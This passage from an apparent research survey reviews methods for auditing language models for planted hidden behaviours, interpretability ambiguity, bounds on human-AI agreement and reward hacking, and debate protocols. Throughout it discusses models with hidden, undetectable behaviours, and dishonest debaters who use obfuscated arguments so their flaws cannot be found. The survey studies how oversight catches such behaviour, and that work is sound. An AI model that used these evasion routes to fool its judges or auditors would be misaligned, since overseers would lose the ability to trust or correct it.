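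*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all seven AuditBench models in its main test. The researchers started with 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour in response to more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and far more often than an unmodified model did. The result therefore shows little about behaviours that appear rarely.

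*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to report what they have learned. The researchers fine-tune many copies of a model to behave in chosen ways, then train one small add-on that makes all the copies describe their own behaviour. The add-on also worked on models fine-tuned in very different ways, and it achieved the best results so far on an existing auditing benchmark. The method adds a new kind of data, because the researchers planted the behaviours and so know the correct report for every copy. It still depends on generalization from planted behaviours to ones that nobody planted.

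*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject strongly biases its activations, and that simple tools can identify the subject from those biases. A model that picked up a fact or a goal gradually, over the course of broad training, may not have such an obvious trace. Audits of planted secrets could therefore overestimate how well the same tools would work on that model.

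### When several explanations fit

Reading a belief from a model's activations requires some confidence that the explanation of those activations is correct. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of a network's components that reproduces a behaviour on its own. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) listed every candidate explanation for some very small networks and found that several incompatible ones met the usual criteria.

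*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a simple example. An input X is 0 or 1, two components A and B both copy it, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A alone, B alone, and both together all reproduce the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B tie. But if researchers set B to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1 and the circuit with only A outputs 0. If a quarter of the tests set B to 1, and X is 0 half the time, that circuit is wrong in at least 12.5% of tests. Only the circuit with both components is always right under interventions, so interventional data makes the explanation identifiable.

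The problem also occurs in real language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less so when it was confident. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that they changed the explanation and produced circuits that weren't interchangeable.

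Sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a long list of simpler features, have a similar difficulty. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that repeated training can produce the same list of features without determining which ones are active on a given input. The paper also gives a condition under which both the list and the active features are nearly determined.

When reading a model's beliefs, this kind of ambiguity is harmless if every explanation that fits gives the same answer. A and B, for example, are interchangeable as long as both copy the input. The ambiguity is harmful if one signal in the vault's predictor tracks the diamond and another tracks what people will believe about it. The two signals agree in every scene that people can label, so a probe could read either one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out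 that many probes can be equally accurate while reading different directions in the activations, and that accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses.

Interventions could also help distinguish a signal that represents the diamond itself from one that represents only what people will believe before someone pulls the picture away. Switching the signal to "gone" should change the footage that the predictor expects after that point only if the signal represents the diamond. Researchers first have to find a candidate signal and think of a suitable test. Natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, might suggest candidates. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread recommends them for generating hypotheses in audits.

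*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defends the view that networks contain explanations that people can extract and understand. The paper acknowledges that success depends on a conjecture it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. An ontology mismatch would seriously challenge this conjecture, because a network's explanation might then use concepts that people don't have.

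### Natural generalization or a guarantee

Some researchers expect truthful reporting to generalize without much help. The predictor has to understand the scene anyway, so the easiest way to answer a question may be to translate what it already represents. Christiano and colleagues themselves find this plausible. Wen and colleagues argue that pretrained models already have concepts such as truth and that developers only need to elicit them. The probes that worked better in larger models support this view, as does the generalization from number comparisons to malicious code.

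Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however training shapes the model, because they fear that a method that works on human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to find another. In 2021 Christiano put the chance that a method that meets this standard exists at about 50%. Under this standard, a single counterexample, even an unlikely one, is enough to reject a proposal. The impossibility theorem and the list of failed penalties therefore don't show that ordinary training usually produces a human simulator.

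The two sides could also disagree about whether a model's knowledge becomes easier to elicit as models improve. Models' representation of truth may become clearer, which would make it easier to find. But they may also come to rely on concepts that people lack, which would make translation harder, while a human simulator would stay as simple as before. Tests on questions that people can answer would mostly detect the first effect.

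In a fairer test, researchers would train a reporter on labels from people they know how to fool, then question it about scenes designed to fool those people. If reporters kept giving true answers as the underlying models grew more capable, the case for natural generalization would be much stronger. It still wouldn't be a guarantee, because the next model might organize its knowledge differently.

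## Information that is present but too costly to use

Data can determine an answer that would take too long to work out. The number 8,633 is the product of two primes. Only one pair fits, and trying divisors in turn soon finds 89 and 97. A 617-digit product of two primes also determines its factors, but trying divisors could take about 10³⁰⁸ steps. Faster methods exist, but no known method would finish in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer, even though checking a proposed answer takes only one multiplication.

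As with the encrypted messages mentioned earlier, the information is present, but there may be no better algorithm for using it. This case therefore differs from both missing information and simple poor use of information. The lower bounds in earlier sections don't capture the difficulty because they concern only the amount of data needed and assume unlimited computation.

Suppose only one setting of 40 on-off switches is safe. If we have the code of a program that recognizes the safe setting, the code determines the answer, but finding it by trying every setting could take 1.1 trillion runs. If only a person can recognize the safe setting, each trial also needs a new judgement, so judgements can be the scarce resource. Best-of-N requires a similar search when the base policy almost never gives a good answer. Cryptographers have also shown that, under standard assumptions, a model can contain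 hidden behaviour that no feasible test would reveal.

### What people and AI systems must tell each other

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies both costs, communication and computing, by treating alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. The framework has five quantities:

- N agents, which include people and AI systems.
- M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1.
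- D possible states for each task.
- A tolerance ε, the largest acceptable difference between two agents' expected scores.
- A failure probability δ.

Each agent starts with its own beliefs about the state and some private knowledge. The agents exchange messages, such as their current expected scores, and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They agree once every pair's expected scores on every objective differ by at most ε, with probability above 1 − δ. If a person expects a plan to score 0.80 on privacy and an AI expects 0.74, they agree when ε is 0.1, though both may be wrong.

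Nayebi proves that for some objectives and starting beliefs, every way of communicating requires at least

bits exchanged ≥ constant × M × N² × log(1/ε)

With 5 objectives, 10 agents and a tolerance of 0.01, the product is about 3,300 bits, leaving out the constant. Doubling the number of objectives doubles it, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Agents with unlimited computing power would still have to communicate, because an agent can't calculate what only another agent knows.

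But 3,300 bits is less than a page of text. The bound becomes prohibitive only with enormous numbers of objectives or agents. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, which is true if, for example, those values require a separate objective for every state. The bound is much less worrying if most human values follow from a few principles.

The number of states doesn't appear in this general bound. It does appear in a stronger one for a narrower class of protocols, where the minimum is proportional to

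M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

Here ν measures how far apart the agents' beliefs are at the start. If a state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion, so D × ν is about 500 million when ν is 0.5. This bound assumes that the agents first use a particular method to construct shared starting beliefs, that each bit they send shifts the relative likelihood of states by at most a fixed factor, and that their private knowledge has a certain structure. A different kind of protocol might avoid this bound.

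Agents who start with the same beliefs can avoid it. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, cites Scott Aaronson's proof that two such agents need a number of messages proportional to 1/(δε²), however many states there are. That is 1,000 messages when δ and ε are both 0.1, again leaving out the constant. But people and AI systems can't count on starting with the same beliefs.

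### Agents with limited computing

Nayebi then considers agents that can only look up an objective's score in a given state and draw samples from one another's beliefs. An algorithm still brings them to agreement, but its guaranteed running time grows exponentially with the number of states. Even with two agents, one objective, shared starting beliefs, and ε and δ both at one half, the bound on running time is a number with about 19 trillion digits if the agents must also pass as ideal reasoners. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't show that agreement has to take that long.

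The lower bound for these agents covers only sampling-tree protocols, in which agents draw samples in advance to estimate what the others believe. For D states, Nayebi constructs two agents whose beliefs differ by only about e^(−D) because of one very rare state. Any such protocol then needs at least about e^D samples, which is ten trillion for 30 states.

#### Is reward hacking inevitable?

Nayebi concludes from these results that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. This claim depends on two worst-case bounds: the sampling-tree bound, with its rare state, for agents with limited computing power, and the narrower communication bound, with all its assumptions, for agents with unlimited computing power.

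Neither result includes an agent that optimizes a proxy reward. A rare state that nobody sampled leads to reward hacking only if the reward is wrong in that state and optimization can bring the state about. Both assumptions are plausible, but they aren't part of the theorems. The exponential sample requirement also comes from random sampling. Agents in this model can look up scores directly, so they could check an objective in all 30 states with 30 look-ups. Real tasks have far too many states for that, so the results do support the more modest conclusion that random sampling can't feasibly guarantee that a reward is right everywhere.

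Nayebi suggests that developers reduce communication by settling on a small set of objectives that most people accept. One candidate is corrigibility, which roughly means that an AI accepts correction and shutdown. To reduce computing, developers can test the states where failure would be most serious instead of covering all states evenly. If testers have some idea of where to look and can make a dangerous state come up once in 1,000 tests instead of once in ten trillion, 3,000 tests have a 95% chance of including it. Nayebi also recommends interactive protocols that exploit the structure of a task.

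### Debate as a cheaper way to judge

Debate is one such protocol, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person judges between them. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in 2018 for training AI on tasks that people can't check directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) work out how little judging debate can require. Suppose an AI drafts a contract and justifies it in 10,000 steps, each of which a person could check.

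1. The AI writes out all the steps.
2. A second AI, the critic, points to one step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. The first AI wins if the step is right, and the critic wins if it is wrong.

If the conclusion is wrong, at least one step is wrong, and an honest critic can find it by checking them all. A dishonest critic has no error to point to when every step is right. The judge therefore makes one judgement instead of 10,000. The honest side needs only slightly more computing than the steps themselves take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing. The method is called doubly efficient because it saves effort for both the judge and the honest debater.

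The guarantee requires an argument that an AI can write out, and people could check, in full. Both systems must also accurately predict what a judge would say about each step. Judges may answer inconsistently, as long as small changes in their answers have a limited effect on the conclusion. If the conclusion changes by at most K times as much as the answers do, the number of judgements grows with K². The published protocol would use about 20 million judgements even when K is 1, so the theorem shows how the number grows but doesn't give a practical one.

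*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. In a debate about a calculation with a billion elementary operations, the first AI writes down the result of each operation, and the critic uses 30 bits to identify a faulty one. The judge reads those 30 bits, the operation's result and its two inputs, for a total of 33 bits. In the paper's model, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so it measures only the judge's effort.

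### Flaws that neither side can find

Some arguments are too long to write out. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a model that solves a problem quickly using patterns it learned in training, even though an argument that people could check might need as many steps as there are items in the training data. In recursive debate, one AI splits its claim into a few subclaims, a critic challenges one, and they repeat this until the dispute is small enough to judge. With ten subclaims each time, nine rounds can reach any one of a billion steps.

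This works only if an honest critic knows which subclaim to challenge. In an obfuscated argument, both sides may know there is a flaw, but neither can find it. Suppose the dispute is over whether the 617-digit number is prime. A fast test shows that it isn't, without revealing its factors. A dishonest AI says it is prime, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both sides know one of these ten claims is false, but finding out which would eventually mean factoring the number. If the critic can only guess, it has about a one-in-ten chance of picking the false one in each round.

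The judge can't reject every long argument in which the critic finds no flaw, because an honest argument has no flaw to find. Dishonest arguments of this kind also came up when people debated physics problems, so the problem isn't confined to number theory.

#### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI, the prover, gives an answer and splits it into subclaims. Another, the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate repeats on that subclaim until a person judges the last one. The prover first earns a reward if the estimator finds its answer probable. It then gains when it correctly names the direction of the estimator's error and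 loses when it doesn't, in proportion to the size of the error.

In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% chance of being true while ruling out that all ten are true. If the prover picks one and says that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. The obfuscated argument therefore gains the prover nothing on average, even though nobody has found the factor.

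If an honest prover can answer every subclaim and its argument is stable, the theorem guarantees it a minimum average reward against any estimator. For any dishonest prover, some estimator limits the prover's average reward to about that minimum multiplied by the share of questions the prover answers correctly. This limit doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can make the protocol reject a true answer but doesn't help a false one.

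An argument is stable with parameter ρ if, when each subclaim has a small chance of being wrong, the conclusion's chance of being wrong is at most ρ times as large. A July 2026 revision adopted this definition after its authors found an error in the original main theorem. The table compares two kinds of ten-level argument, leaving out constants.

| Each claim depends on | ρ | Debates needed for a useful training signal |
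| --- | --- | --- |
| Three true subclaims, all of them necessary | 3 | 59,000 |
| Three true subclaims, any two of which are enough | 1.5 | 58 |

The first argument has 59,000 steps at the bottom level, so debating it takes almost as much work as checking them all. The second benefits from debate because it has more evidence than it needs. Many scientific claims may also have extra evidence, but a mathematical proof usually fails if any step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts and debate the rest.

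The protocol has drawbacks even for stable arguments. The limit on the estimator's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims per round, which is 512 for three subclaims but about a billion for ten. The theorem also shows only that a good estimator exists. The proof constructs it from the correct answers, so developers would have to hope that ordinary training finds one.

### Checking with a single AI

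Debate also relies on a suitable opponent. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that one system may be more capable than the other and that both may be untruthful. They show that a judge can instead check a single AI's work if the conclusion would survive changes to a small fraction of the human judgements behind it. Suppose it would survive changes to any 1% of them. A false conclusion then requires more than 1% of the reported judgements to be wrong, and 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those. The judge must also verify the calculation that connects the judgements, for which they adapt methods from cryptography.

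They cite a proof that no such protocol works for every calculation. If the conclusion depends on every judgement, the judge may have to check them all. They also give a protocol for cases where the judgements or database entries follow a simple algebraic formula, but human judgements are unlikely to follow one.

All of these protocols treat the judge's answers as the standard of correctness. Debate may help with errors that raters overlook, since a critic can point to a false citation. It doesn't help if raters would still choose the wrong answer after seeing the error. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras leave open whether debate can work when judges are consistently wrong about some questions.
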